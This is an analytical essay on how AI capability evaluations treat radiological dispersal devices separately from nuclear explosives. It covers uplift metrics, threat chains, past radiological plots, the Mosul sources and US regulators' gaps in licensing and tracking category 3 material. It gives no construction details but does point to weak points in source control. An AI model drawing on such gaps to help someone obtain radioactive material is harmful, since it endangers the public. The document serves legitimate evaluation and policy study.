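# Radiological dispersal devices as a separate target for AI capability evaluation

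## How a radiological device differs from a nuclear explosive

A radiological dispersal device (RDD) spreads radioactive material to contaminate people or places. The best-known kind, the "dirty bomb", uses a conventional explosive to do this. A nuclear explosive is a weapon that gets its energy from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei. The two differ in their physics, their materials and the people likely to try to build them. Companies and governments that test AI models for dangerous abilities usually group both under CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), and they often treat the last two as one subject. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, does this when it describes its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* as dealing with "nuclear and radiological threats".

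A radioactive material contains atoms with unstable nuclei. Each of these nuclei eventually emits radiation, as a particle or a burst of energy, and changes into something else. Breaking the material up or blowing it across a street spreads the atoms over a wider area but doesn't make them decay any faster. The force of a dirty bomb's blast therefore comes entirely from the chemical explosive, which scatters the radioactive material.

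A nuclear explosive depends on a chain reaction, which *Nuclear 101*, a tutorial from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains in simple terms. A neutron splits the nucleus of a fissile atom such as uranium-235, releasing a great deal of energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei nearby. A reactor holds the process steady, with each split leading on average to one more, but in a bomb the number of splits multiplies. If it doubles every round, one split becomes roughly a million billion billion after eighty rounds, and the energy comes out all at once. The materials ordinarily found in medical and industrial sources cannot sustain such a chain reaction in any quantity. Only fissile material can, which in practice means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Even then the weapon needs a working design, because the energy from the first splits starts pushing the material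 apart and a poor design fizzles.

Radiological dispersal devices and nuclear explosives differ in the materials and specialist knowledge they require, and both differences matter for assessing an AI model. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) found that states control almost all nuclear weapons, fissile material and weapon-design expertise. Radioactive sources are kept in hospitals, laboratories and industrial sites, often under weaker protection. The National Academies committee also put the technical barriers to a radiological dispersal device far below those to a nuclear explosive.

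The harm differs in kind as well as in size. A crude nuclear explosive in a major city could kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in its *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs* (2022), expects most RDDs to release too little radiation to kill anyone or cause severe illness, and calls the dirty bomb a weapon of "mass disruption" that works through contamination and fear. A terrorist group could get a nuclear explosive only if a state was complicit, its controls failed, or the state itself failed. An RDD requires none of these, so the National Academies committee thought it the likelier weapon. The committee based this judgement on the barriers to acquiring each weapon, and knew of no terrorist group that had acquired either in the preceding fifteen years.

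A chatbot supplies knowledge, and an RDD requires less of it than a nuclear explosive does. But knowledge is not the main obstacle to a crude nuclear explosive either. As the National Academies committee recalled, a congressional advisory office thought as early as 1977 that a small group could possibly design one if given the fissile material. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, likewise treat access to material as the main bottleneck. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) suggests that if attackers lack material, it is hard to identify nuclear knowledge that is dangerous on its own, and that stress-testing the security of nuclear sites may be worth more than testing AI models.

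That reasoning is sound for a nuclear explosive, where guarded fissile material is the obstacle, but it does not automatically apply to an RDD. If the material for an RDD is easier to obtain, a lack of know-how might be what stops somebody, and a model that supplied it would matter. Or an RDD might require so little know-how that a model's help would make no difference. Testing a model on weapon physics will not show which is true.

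### Three harms under one word

The term "radiological" also covers devices that don't disperse material. A radiological exposure device irradiates people from a source that stays in one piece, so removing the source removes most of the hazard. An explosion is obvious immediately, but people may receive a dose from an exposure device for a long time without knowing it. According to the National Academies, the exposure may be discovered only when patients turn up with radiation injuries.

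Sabotaging a nuclear facility differs from using either weapon because the radioactive material is already there, in a reactor or a fuel store, and the saboteur has to get past the guards, barriers and safety systems that keep it in. The possible release is also on a different scale. Lackner and Kara illustrate the worst case with the 1986 Chernobyl accident, whose radiation effects remain significant nearly forty years later.

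International law distinguishes radiological devices from nuclear explosives. The 2005 *International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism* defines a "device" as either any nuclear explosive device or any "radioactive material dispersal or radiation-emitting device" that could cause death, serious injury or substantial damage through its radiological properties. It separately covers damage to a nuclear facility that releases radioactive material or risks doing so.

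AI evaluators have drawn this distinction less carefully. Lackner and Kara cover the theft of fissile material and the sabotage of facilities, and they state in a footnote that they exclude sites holding high-activity radioactive sources to keep the project manageable. That is a fair choice for a first study, but it leaves out the material an RDD would need. A reader who knew only that the industry was working on "nuclear and radiological threats" would not guess that this material was excluded.

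An evaluation's label can cover more than the evaluation tested. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-weight models (models that anyone may download and run), has a section headed "CBRNE", with the E for explosives. The evaluators assumed a moderately skilled attacker making a weapon at home, so they left out biological weapons, which need special equipment, and nuclear weapons, whose components are hard to procure. At most three of the five categories remain, and they share a single verdict, that the model's recipes were insufficient for assembly at home and added nothing to what is already on the web. The report states the exclusions openly, but anyone who copies "CBRNE: safe to release" into a comparison of models will omit them and be unable to tell how much of the verdict rests on radiological questions.

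Evaluators have to specify which harm they are testing for, because the obstacles to each are very different. If a model could spot a weakness in a power plant's published safety analyses, that would raise concerns about sabotage, but evaluators could infer almost nothing from it about RDDs.

### Uplift, baselines and threat chains

The usual measure of danger in this field is marginal uplift, the increase in what a person can do with an AI model compared with a stated baseline without it. In its simplest form it is a subtraction:

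marginal uplift = performance with the model − performance on the baseline

The baseline is the set of tools that the comparison group may use, and it is almost never empty. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend giving that group web search, documentation and whatever else people ordinarily have, since a comparison with people who lack these tools would make the model look more useful than it is. They criticize reports on red-teaming, in which testers try to coax harmful output from a model, for rarely including a baseline. This omission is serious for RDDs because the more of the relevant knowledge is public, the better the comparison group will do with a search engine, and the less a model can add.

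Vaccaro and colleagues divide instead of subtracting, so their measure goes to infinity when unaided people cannot do the task at all. They treat an infinite result as the sign of a new capability. They also want a third test condition in which the model works alone. Without it, nobody can tell whether the person contributed anything or just passed on the model's answer.

The word "uplift" is vaguer than the formula. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that AI safety researchers use it with risk in mind, while researchers who study human performance use it for any measurable gain from AI, good or bad. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), by Romero-Severson and colleagues, calls the notion "not well defined". Much of the difficulty comes from the word "performance", because an attack involves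 several tasks.

A threat chain breaks an attack into ordered steps, each of which can fail. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets out such chains for an Amazon trial that covered all four weapon types and used an ordinary search engine as the baseline. The radiological chain runs from choosing a material through acquiring and preparing it to releasing it. The nuclear chain begins in much the same way but then moves to transport and a border crossing, and it ends when someone has the smuggled material. The paper defines a nuclear weapon as a device that releases energy by fission or fusion, yet no participant had to plan how to build one. The nuclear part of the trial therefore tested trafficking, which is sensible to test but is not what most readers would take "nuclear" to mean.

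The attacker has to get through every step. If p₁ is the chance of completing the first step, p₂ the chance of completing the second after the first, and so on, the chance of completing all n steps is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

When an attack requires several steps, a near-zero chance of completing any one of them keeps the overall chance of success near zero. A model could explain weapon physics flawlessly and still barely help someone who will never obtain fissile material. An equally good explanation might help more if no step were so difficult. An uplift figure therefore means little unless the evaluator states which steps it covers and whether they include the one most likely to stop a real attacker.

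### What a model knows and what a person can do

Many tests of AI models involve no human attacker, real or simulated. Vaccaro and colleagues report that Google assessed the CBRN risk of an early Gemini model by having domain experts judge whether it could accurately answer fifty adversarial questions. Question sets like this measure the model's knowledge and are quick to run and easy to repeat. Red-teaming goes a little further, but it usually ends once the model produces harmful text, without testing whether a person could act on that text or could have quickly found it elsewhere.

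The best evidence on how knowledge translates into practical ability comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 people with minimal laboratory experience in a real laboratory for eight weeks. The participants worked alone on tasks that together model the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. About half were randomly assigned to use the internet without AI, and the rest to use the internet plus the leading language models of mid-2025. Models of that generation already outperformed experts on written biology benchmarks, but only four of the 77 participants with the models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

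With nine finishers in all, the trial had little power to detect a modest effect, so this result does not prove that the models were useless. The finer measurements suggest some benefit. The group with the models had the higher completion rate at 21 of 22 monitored steps. A post hoc analysis that pooled the tasks put the gain on a typical task at about 1.4 times, though the range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes no gain. The models tested are also well over a year old, and today's are much stronger. The method carries over to other fields. A written exam had suggested a large effect, the finishing rate suggested none, and only the step-by-step record showed something in between. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue for this kind of measurement, which records success at key points along a procedure instead of a single yes or no at the end.

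No one is going to run the equivalent hands-on trial for an RDD. In the Amazon trial, participants wrote plans and experts graded them, and Gupta and colleagues insist that nobody may ever carry out such plans. A written plan shows more than an exam answer because its author had to combine information and make choices, but it doesn't show that the author could carry it out. The grader has to guess, and for radiological weapons that guess is about as close as a test can get to observing someone carry out the plan.

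A single score for "radiological and nuclear" is informative only if the two risks rise and fall together, and the differences in material and know-how give grounds for doubting that they do. Evaluators do have some reasons to combine them. Both subjects draw on the same branch of physics, Gupta and colleagues found that the technical experts they recruited for the two were largely the same people, and one test costs less than two. But suppose, with invented numbers, that a model improves performance by 20 points on radiological tasks and not at all on nuclear ones. The average is 10, which would not reach a developer's warning threshold of 15. A model with the opposite results would also average 10 and fall below the threshold, although it calls for quite different precautions. Does a combined score hide two different risks in practice, as it does in this example?

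## Recorded radiological plots and who was behind them

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and only states have ever built them. The people who have tried to use radioactive material as a weapon are more varied and include a Chechen commander, an al-Qaeda planner in London and a factory mechanic in upstate New York. AI help that matters to a mechanic may be useless to a weapons laboratory, which is another reason to doubt a score that combines nuclear and radiological weapons.

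The usual starting point for counting such plots is a database called POICN (Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors). START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, compiles it from public material. Gupta and colleagues, who used the counts to set thresholds for the Amazon trial, took from it only plots with an apparent intent to release something:

| Weapon type | Plots | Actual uses | Share reaching use | Cases with 100 or more casualties |
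|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 214 | 55% | 11 |
| Biological | 89 | 23 | 26% | 0 |
| Radiological | 42 | 3 | 7% | 0 |

The worst of the radiological cases caused 50 casualties. Among plots that became public, radiological ones are the rarest of the three kinds and the least likely to make progress.

Only three of the 42 plots reached use, too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the plots were independent draws from one stable process (a generous assumption, given how different they are), a 95% confidence interval for the share reaching use would run from about 1.5% to 19.5%. The three releases are even weaker evidence about casualties. Even if half of all radiological releases hurt a hundred people or more, three in a row would all hurt fewer than that one time in eight. The physical explanation given by the NRC is a better reason to expect few deaths from most RDDs, and the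 plot count adds little to it.

The three rows add up to 518 plots, but START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database* lists 517 events in total, including plots too vague for the table. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) gives the same total. Presumably Gupta and colleagues used a later version or counted some plots under two headings. Either would barely change the proportions, but it is unclear whether the 42 include any plots after about 2017, when the published version ends. If they don't, none of those plotters had a modern chatbot, since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the record is a rough baseline for what people manage without one.

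### What the count leaves out

POICN covers ideologically motivated incidents. War on the Rocks reported in a preview that the database excluded incidents with criminal or personal motives, which went into other START collections. START's *Foundational Datasets* describes a separate prototype database for criminal cases.

This exclusion matters for radiological weapons. In 2003 a Chinese court convicted Gu Jiming, a nuclear medicine specialist, of deliberately irradiating a business rival who worked at a hospital in Guangzhou. More than 70 other people at the hospital reported symptoms, which is more than in the worst of the 42 cases. The case doesn't belong among the 42 because Gu's motive was personal, and it also involved exposure without dispersal. Gu had professional expertise, which hardly any of the ideological plotters had. START (2025) makes the general point that criminals can carry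 out attacks at least as sophisticated as those of ideological groups.

Gupta and colleagues also excluded "protoplots", where investigators found, say, a laptop with worrying files but no other sign of a real plan, and cases where someone possessed a weapon purely to threaten people with it. Both exclusions are reasonable for estimating how often would-be attackers succeed, but they require somebody to judge intent from public reports, which can be hard. In 2002 the US attorney general announced the arrest of an American, José Padilla, over an alleged plan to set off a dirty bomb. The government held Padilla for years, and when it put him on trial in 2007 the charges did not mention a dirty bomb. Whether that counts as a plot, a protoplot or neither depends on how far one trusts the original announcement.

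The database also omits plots that nobody discovered or that a government kept secret. The 7% reflects more than technical difficulty. Police stop some plots that might have worked, undercover operations prolong others that would have died out, and some people lose interest. The share of plots reaching use would be low if RDDs were technically hard, but also if they were easy and police took every hint of radiological interest very seriously.

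The three "actual uses" are consistent with press accounts of dirty bombs. Walsh and Keating (2026) write in a Washington Post article, *Prez says government takes report of Iranian plans for dirty bomb*, that nobody has ever used a dirty bomb successfully, and Jeyaretnam (2026) calls such an attack unprecedented in *What to Know About the Threat of a 'Dirty Bomb'*. A dirty bomb needs an explosion, while Gupta and colleagues count any device or material that harms through radiation or contamination as radiological. The word "use" also doesn't imply success.

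### Four plots and where they stopped

Event databases contain little information about the people involved. When START released a companion dataset of 45 non-state perpetrators of radiological and nuclear incidents, Gary Ackerman, who helped compile it and later worked on the Amazon trial, said in START's *Database Spotlight* that "there is not much information on actors". The detail has to come from individual cases, and four of the best documented differ in almost every respect.

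| Case | Actor | Aim | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow, 1995 | Separatist fighters at war with Russia | Coercion and publicity | Material in place, no release |
| Dhiren Barot, arrested 2004 | Al-Qaeda planner with accomplices | Fear and disruption, alongside conventional mass murder | Written proposal |
| James Cummings, died 2008 | Wealthy white supremacist, apparently alone | Unclear | Early collecting of materials |
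| Glendon Crawford, arrested 2013 | Industrial mechanic with one main accomplice | Killing Muslims and others he saw as enemies | Attempt to complete a device |

In November 1995, during the first Chechen war, the commander Shamil Basayev told a Russian television crew where to find a container of radioactive material in a Moscow park. The crew found it, and Basayev used the discovery to suggest that he could do worse. Nobody released the contents. Reluctance to kill does not explain the restraint, because five months earlier his fighters had taken hostages at a hospital in southern Russia, in a siege that killed more than a hundred people. Basayev got worldwide coverage without the container being opened. The episode is often called the first act of radiological terrorism, but it might well fail the test for inclusion in the 42 because its evident purpose was to threaten.

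Barot, a British convert to Islam, wrote proposals for attacks in Britain and the United States. He pleaded guilty in 2006 to conspiracy to murder. He mainly planned conventional explosions and treated a radiological device as a supplementary project. Prosecutors told the court that the device would probably not have killed anyone, though Barot meant it to affect about 500 people. They also accepted that he had received no funding and acquired no bomb-making materials. The judge set a minimum term of 40 years, which the Court of Appeal cut to 30, partly because the plans had never become an actual attempt.

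Investigators discovered Cummings's small amounts of radioactive material and literature on dirty bombs only after his wife shot him dead at their home in Maine in December 2008, following what the court later accepted was prolonged abuse. State officials said the material had posed no danger to the public. Cummings had inherited money and held neo-Nazi views, but his death meant there was no trial to establish what he intended or how far he could have got. According to the public record, no police force was investigating him for this when he died.

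Crawford, a member of the Ku Klux Klan, wanted a machine that would irradiate people without their knowledge. He took the idea to Jewish organizations, which he thought would share his hatred of Muslims, and they reported him. He also sought backing from a Klan leader, who told the FBI. Undercover agents then supplied equipment they had made inoperable. In 2015 a federal jury convicted him, the first conviction under a 2004 US law on radiological dispersal devices, and a judge sentenced him to 30 years in prison. His device would not have dispersed radioactive material, but the law's definition also covers weapons that emit radiation from a fixed source. An "RDD" conviction can therefore involve what the National Academies would call an exposure device.

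An AI model would probably not have changed the outcome for Basayev or Barot. Basayev already had his material and had apparently chosen not to release it. Barot might have produced a better document, but he would still have had no money and nothing to build with. Cummings's case is less clear. He had money, time and privacy, but what he had collected was of little use, so his case is the closest to one where a lack of knowledge could have decided the outcome. Correct information might equally have convinced him that the project was hopeless.

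The Crawford case raises the possibility that a model could help a plotter avoid exposure, a form of uplift that grading a written plan for technical accuracy would miss. Each time a plotter asks someone for help, that person may call the police. Crawford's accomplice, Eric Feight, contributed technical skills and later pleaded guilty to supporting the plot. If a model could replace a skilled accomplice, a plotter would have one less reason to approach other people and risk being reported. The effect would have been limited here, because Crawford was also looking for money and equipment, which a chatbot cannot provide. START's 2025 review suggests that abandoned and failed plots can reveal more about terrorists' capabilities than successful attacks do, and the Crawford case is a good example.

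### Mosul and the question of access

None of these four cases clearly involved a plotter who had dangerous material, wanted to release it and failed for lack of knowledge. Many people therefore assume that keeping dangerous sources out of the wrong hands is all that matters. Events in Mosul came closest to testing that assumption.

Islamic State captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014. In July, Iraq's ambassador to the United Nations reported that militants had seized uranium compounds from the university, and newspapers around the world treated it as a nuclear story. The International Atomic Energy Agency judged the compounds to be low-grade and no significant risk. Specialists were more worried about the city's high-activity radioactive sources, which were made for cancer treatment. The Washington Post revealed in July 2017 that these had stayed in storage throughout the occupation.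 Iraqi forces had found them there after recapturing that part of Mosul earlier in the year.

For more than two years, a group with money, fighters, workshops and a record of mass killing controlled the place where dangerous sources were stored, and did nothing with them. This refutes the claim that access is the only obstacle, if access means having the material within reach. A defender of the claim could reply that a source inside a heavy medical machine was within reach but not yet in the group's possession. That is a reasonable point, but it concedes that having the material within reach is not enough, because removing a source and getting it into usable form also takes knowledge, equipment or nerve.

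It is still unclear why the group left the sources alone. An Iraqi health official told the Post, in effect, that the militants were not clever enough. They may not have known what was there or understood what it could do. This is plausible for 2014, when Islamic State was taking over a whole city at once, but less so for the following years, when the group was running the hospitals and hospital staff knew what the machines contained. That knowledge may not have reached the commanders, however, and nobody has published internal records that would settle the question.

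American officials and outside experts tended to think the militants had stayed away from the source out of fear. A strong source can seriously injure or kill someone who mishandles it, and the militants may have known just enough to recognize the danger. Even militants willing to die in an attack could have feared handling it, because dying of radiation sickness beforehand would do nothing for their cause.

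Or Islamic State may have had no use for an RDD. It had ample conventional explosives and little reason to contaminate land it meant to govern. International investigators concluded that it used chemical weapons in Syria in 2015, so a general reluctance to use unconventional weapons can't be the reason. But chemical weapons have an immediate effect on a battlefield, and most RDDs would not. There are also hints that people connected to the group had some interest in radiological or nuclear matters. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, Belgian police found that a suspect had covert video of a nuclear official's home, though they never established its purpose.

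These explanations have different implications for AI. If ignorance was the obstacle, a model that can answer ordinary questions about medical equipment might have quickly removed it. If the obstacle was fear, accurate information about radiation could have either reassured people or scared them off. If the group had no interest, even the best model would have made no difference. The evidence seems to fit a mixture of fear and low interest somewhat better than ignorance, but this is one case, involving an organization that was fighting a war on several fronts. It can show that having territory and material isn't sufficient, but not which missing factor would have been enough.

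### The 2026 reports about Iran

In November 2026, with the United States and Iran at war, CNN reported that US intelligence had picked up Iranian planning for a possible attack in Washington with a dirty bomb or a chemical weapon (Lillis, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, *Iran developing plans for possible dirty bomb or chemical attack in DC*). CNN's sources saw no credible imminent threat. According to The New Indian Express's summary, *US intel indicates Iran is drawing up plans for potential 'dirty bomb'* (2026), the sources called the planning detailed but disagreed about how sound the intelligence was. One said it was "a matter of debate" whether Iran had the people in place to act. Another described intercepted Iranian claims that bomb-making materials were already hidden inside the United States.

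President Trump said the government was looking into the report and took such threats very seriously. His spokeswoman, Lauren Bis, said that "at this time there are no credible threats to the homeland." Walsh and Keating quote both and add that the Post had not independently confirmed CNN's reporting. The Iranian foreign ministry called the story baseless and fabricated. On 23 November, Express News' *ایران کا امریکا پر ڈرٹی بم حملے کے الزام کو مسترد کرنے* (2026) reported that the ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baqaei, had repeated the denial and said the accusation was meant to protect the US government from answering to the public for an illegal war. It also notes that the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had not confirmed any immediate threat.

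The allegation therefore rests on anonymous officials who disagree among themselves, in wartime, when each government has an interest in how the other appears. The Padilla case is a reason for caution, because a named cabinet member made that accusation in public and it never reached a jury. Even if the reports are accurate, they describe preparing an option, which is a much earlier stage than an attempt. They are poor evidence that an attack was coming, though they do suggest that US officials consider a state-sponsored RDD plausible enough to plan for.

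One case of a state killing someone with radioactive material is well documented. A British public inquiry concluded in 2016 that two men had fatally poisoned the former Russian security officer Alexander Litvinenko in London in 2006, probably under the direction of Russia's security service, the FSB. The poisoning left traces of contamination at sites across the city. The POICN database covers only non-state actors, so it excludes killings of this kind.

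A sponsor lets someone carry out an attack without understanding the weapon. A lone plotter has to find material, learn what to do with it and act, all without help. A government with a nuclear program already has specialists and radioactive material, and it can send simple instructions to someone who has no expertise. That person might be as unskilled as Barot or Cummings, but the operation is far more capable than anything they could have managed.

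Iran's record suggests that such operations fail for different reasons. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, cites a dataset of 157 Iranian foreign operations over five years, of which 75 involved Iranian agents, 55 terrorist proxies and 22 criminal proxies. It also links Iran or its proxies to 27 plots in the United States. Yet Walsh and Keating report that Iranian agents are not publicly known to have carried out a successful attack there in decades. In 2011 US prosecutors charged Manssor Arbabsiar, a used-car salesman from Texas, with plotting to kill the Saudi ambassador. The plot, which was not radiological, failed because the supposed drug-cartel members he relied on were working for the US Drug Enforcement Administration, so more technical knowledge would not have helped.

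A chatbot can add little to what a sponsor's scientists know about radiation. It might help a proxy plan, translate or solve an unexpected problem when the handlers are out of contact, but a test of radiological knowledge would not measure those general abilities.

### Which attackers to simulate

Gupta and colleagues gave their radiological participants the role of a lone man with an extremist ideology, $7,500 and no organization behind him. They judged that ideology a poor fit for the nuclear scenario and substituted a black-market smuggler with $75,000. The contrast is sensible because the best-documented non-state nuclear activity is trafficking. Al-Qaeda, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and other non-state groups have wanted nuclear explosives, but none has come close to getting them. Authorities recovered the material in 19 of 23 known thefts or unauthorized transfers of the most dangerous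 nuclear materials. A realistic nuclear evaluation has to assume a smuggler or a government that already employs physicists, while a radiological one has to cover a much wider range of people.

The trial also required its radiological participants to have taken at least one college-level course touching on radiation, and excluded anyone who had completed a relevant degree. The rationale was that untrained people cannot act on a model's guidance and highly trained people don't need it. None of the people in the documented cases clearly falls within this range. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that Barot or Cummings had studied radiation. Crawford had a trade and practical skill, which a list of courses would not capture, and Gu's training far exceeded the trial's upper limit.

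That doesn't make the band wrong, because an evaluation is supposed to find people whom a model would newly enable, and a record of past plots can't include them. The assumption that complete novices cannot use a model's help is the weaker part of the argument. Whether they can depends on how patiently and how well the model explains things, and models have been improving at that. The floor ought to be lower for an RDD, which requires less specialist knowledge than a nuclear explosive. The trial had no floor for its nuclear scenario, on the grounds that ordinary coursework is little help with smuggling.

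The upper limit should also be reconsidered, because someone who works with radioactive sources may know a great deal about radiation and nothing about the other steps in a threat chain. Calling such a person "already capable" treats expertise in one step as expertise in all of them. The Guangzhou case suggests that a trained insider with a private grudge can hurt more people than any of the ideological plotters behind the 42 radiological cases. A model might help an insider most with the subjects his training left out.

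If an evaluator can test only one profile, it should be the poorly trained ideologue, alone or with a single accomplice, because this kind of person recurs in the recorded plots and is plausibly the one a knowledgeable assistant could help most. The insider should come next. In a third variant, based on Mosul, participants would start with the acquisition step already completed, so that the test measures what knowledge adds once access is no longer the obstacle. A radiological uplift trial can leave out the government scientist, because a lack of information that a chatbot could provide is unlikely to be what stops a state from using an RDD.

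## Undercover purchases and the control of radioactive material

Islamic State had dangerous radioactive sources within reach in Mosul because it had captured the city. In a country at peace, attackers first have to get past a licensing system, and how often they would succeed affects how much an AI model's help would matter. The best public evidence of how often they would succeed comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress and has tested the American licensing system undercover three times. It reported the results in 2007, 2016 and 2022.

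### Why there are so many sources

A radioactive source gives off radiation for years without a power supply, so it can work inside a compact device, on a building site or in a hospital with unreliable electricity. Doctors use sources to treat cancer, manufacturers use them to sterilize medical instruments, and inspectors use them to look for flaws in metal. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) proposed rule *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026), the United States has about 80,000 quantities of radioactive material in the two most dangerous categories. The NRC regulates them together with "agreement states", which license users within their own borders. Indiana became the 41st agreement state in September 2026.

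The categories come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which ranks sources from 1 (most dangerous) to 5 by how badly they could injure someone who came close to them without protection. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) describes category 2 as very dangerous to people, category 3 as dangerous, category 4 as unlikely to be dangerous and category 5 as very unlikely to be. The rank depends on both the material and how much radioactivity is left, so a source can move to a less dangerous category as it decays. JAEA mentions one source, lost from regulatory control, that had fallen from category 3 to the level of category 4 by the time the authorities reported it.

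The categories rank radioactive material by its danger to health and don't account for the cost of cleaning up a contaminated district or keeping people out of it. American rules require the strictest security only for categories 1 and 2, and GAO and the NRC have argued for years about whether category 3 should get more.

### The three tests

GAO warned in 2003 that weak licensing could let terrorists obtain radioactive material, and the NRC responded with new guidance for the officials who examine applications. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007), requested by a Senate subcommittee, found that this response was not enough. Undercover investigators obtained an NRC license and then agreements to buy devices containing a dangerous quantity of material. The NRC told the Senate that the investigators had also applied for a license in Maryland, an agreement state, but withdrew the application when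 the licensing officer decided to visit the site.

The NRC suspended its licensing program on 1 June 2007, the day GAO informed it of the findings. Eleven days later it issued stricter guidance that generally required a site visit or a face-to-face meeting before anyone received a new license. It played down the danger in public, saying that the dirty bomb GAO had in mind would give people about as much radiation as a CAT scan of the chest and stomach (NRC 2007).

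GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) found that the controls had improved since then, though unevenly. Investigators applied for three licenses, each in a different place. In two cases, the visiting officials asked enough questions to reject the application. In the third, the official accepted the investigators' assurances, and GAO obtained a license and suppliers' commitments to sell it a category 2 quantity of radioactive material. The procedure was the same in each case, but the outcome depended on how carefully the official followed it.

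The NRC neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations. It had already written to the agreement states about the importance of checks before licensing, run extra training and set up working groups with the states. But the NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation* concluded that the existing regulations "remain adequate, consistent with the risks they pose".

GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) tested a later stage, the checks suppliers make when a buyer claims to hold a license. Investigators bought a category 3 quantity from each of two American vendors. GAO refused delivery, and the material went safely back to the senders. This time the NRC agreed that sellers should verify category 3 licenses with the regulator and said it would have new rules by late 2023, but it planned no immediate correction.

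GAO made eight recommendations to the NRC across the three reports, and keeps a public record of their status:

| Report | Recommendation to the NRC | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Improve the screening of applicants and consider mandatory site visits | Implemented |
| 2007 | Check regularly that examiners apply new guidance | Implemented |
| 2007 | Explore ways to prevent counterfeit licenses | Implemented |
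| 2016 | Track category 3 sources and licenses centrally | Open |
| 2016 | Make sellers confirm category 3 licenses with the regulator | Open |
| 2016 | Consider on-site security reviews for unknown applicants | Implemented |
| 2022 | Make sellers verify category 3 licenses immediately | Open |
| 2022 | Make licenses harder to alter or forge | Open |

The NRC has carried out most of GAO's recommendations about applicants but few of those about sales and tracking. GAO closed its 2007 recommendation on counterfeit licenses because the NRC had started meeting new applicants in person. Those meetings help keep licenses away from impostors but do little to prevent the counterfeiting of licenses already issued, and GAO had to raise the subject again fifteen years later.

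### A tied vote, and the rules in 2026

In 2017, NRC staff advised against both central tracking and mandatory verification for category 3. The agency changed its position on verification in December 2021, seven months before GAO published its third test. A year after that change, the staff sent the commissioners a draft rule requiring anyone transferring a category 3 quantity to first check the recipient's license, either through an existing online system or by contacting the authority that issued it.

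In March 2024 the commissioners split two to two. The NRC discontinued the rule, giving no reason in its notice (Federal Register, 2024) except that the commissioners were "unable to reach a decision". In June 2024 the NRC confirmed that it had stopped nearly all work on the related recommendations, according to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024), which has the same main title as the report on the purchases. By GAO's count, the NRC had not implemented 11 of the 18 recommendations it had received on the subject since 2012. GAO then suggested that Congress consider directing the NRC to track all category 3 material and strengthen license verification.

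As of March 2026, the NRC had taken no further action on verification. It had also postponed work on making licenses harder to forge, which it now expects to finish in the first quarter of 2027.

The dispute is partly about what counts as harm. The NRC bases its rules on deaths and radiation injuries, and by that standard a category 3 source is much less worrying than a category 1 source. GAO also counts economic damage, and says that dispersing a single category 3 quantity could cost billions of dollars. HSToday, reporting on GAO's work, adds the deaths and injuries that a chaotic evacuation could cause. The NRC and GAO could both be right about the same source. The CAT scan comparison, even if accurate, does not measure the cost of contaminating a business district.

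GAO seems to have the stronger case on verification. The draft rule relied on an existing system or a call to the regulator, and the NRC had said it agreed with the idea. GAO's case for tracking every category 3 source centrally is harder to judge, because tracking would be a continuing burden on many users and would mainly help after a source has gone missing.

Meanwhile the NRC is moving to loosen other rules. An executive order of May 2025 told it to revise its regulations wholesale, and in April 2026 it proposed to remove or relax some security requirements for categories 1 and 2. For example, refresher security training would take place at least every three years instead of every year. Employers would also no longer have to re-investigate people with unescorted access every ten years. The NRC argues that no re-investigation since the requirement took effect in 2013 has led an employer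 to revoke anyone's access, and that employers can still withdraw access at any time.

That argument has some merit, but the record covers little more than one ten-year cycle, and a check can deter people without catching anyone. The Guangzhou case shows that a trusted employee can become dangerous years after being hired. The NRC also argues more broadly that license holders would still have to detect and respond to any unauthorized removal, regardless of the paperwork.

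The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) listed 23 November 2026 as the publication date for the final version. A separate proposal from May 2026, which the NRC (2026) described as "sweeping updates" to the licensing of medical and industrial materials, has the same deadline. In July the agency also held meetings on another proposal, which would amend the security rules for categories 1 and 2 (Nuclear News, *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules*, 2026).

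### What goes missing

The IAEA has kept a database of nuclear and other radioactive material outside regulatory control since the 1990s. By the end of 2025 it held 4,626 incidents, of which 730 were thefts or attempted thefts, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Nuclear Engineering International gives the breakdown by intent:

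| Connection with trafficking or malicious use | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or likely | 359 | 8% |
| Undetermined | 1,120 | 24% |
| Absent or unlikely | 3,147 | 68% |

Most of the lost and stolen items were sources from industry, medicine or laboratories. Devices that contain them can look valuable as scrap metal, so a thief may not know or care what is inside. Where investigators established a motive for trafficking, it was mainly money. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) quotes the agency's view that most traffickers show "a lack of resources and technical proficiency". A few recent cases looked better organized. Some sellers had no radioactive material and were trying to cheat the buyer.

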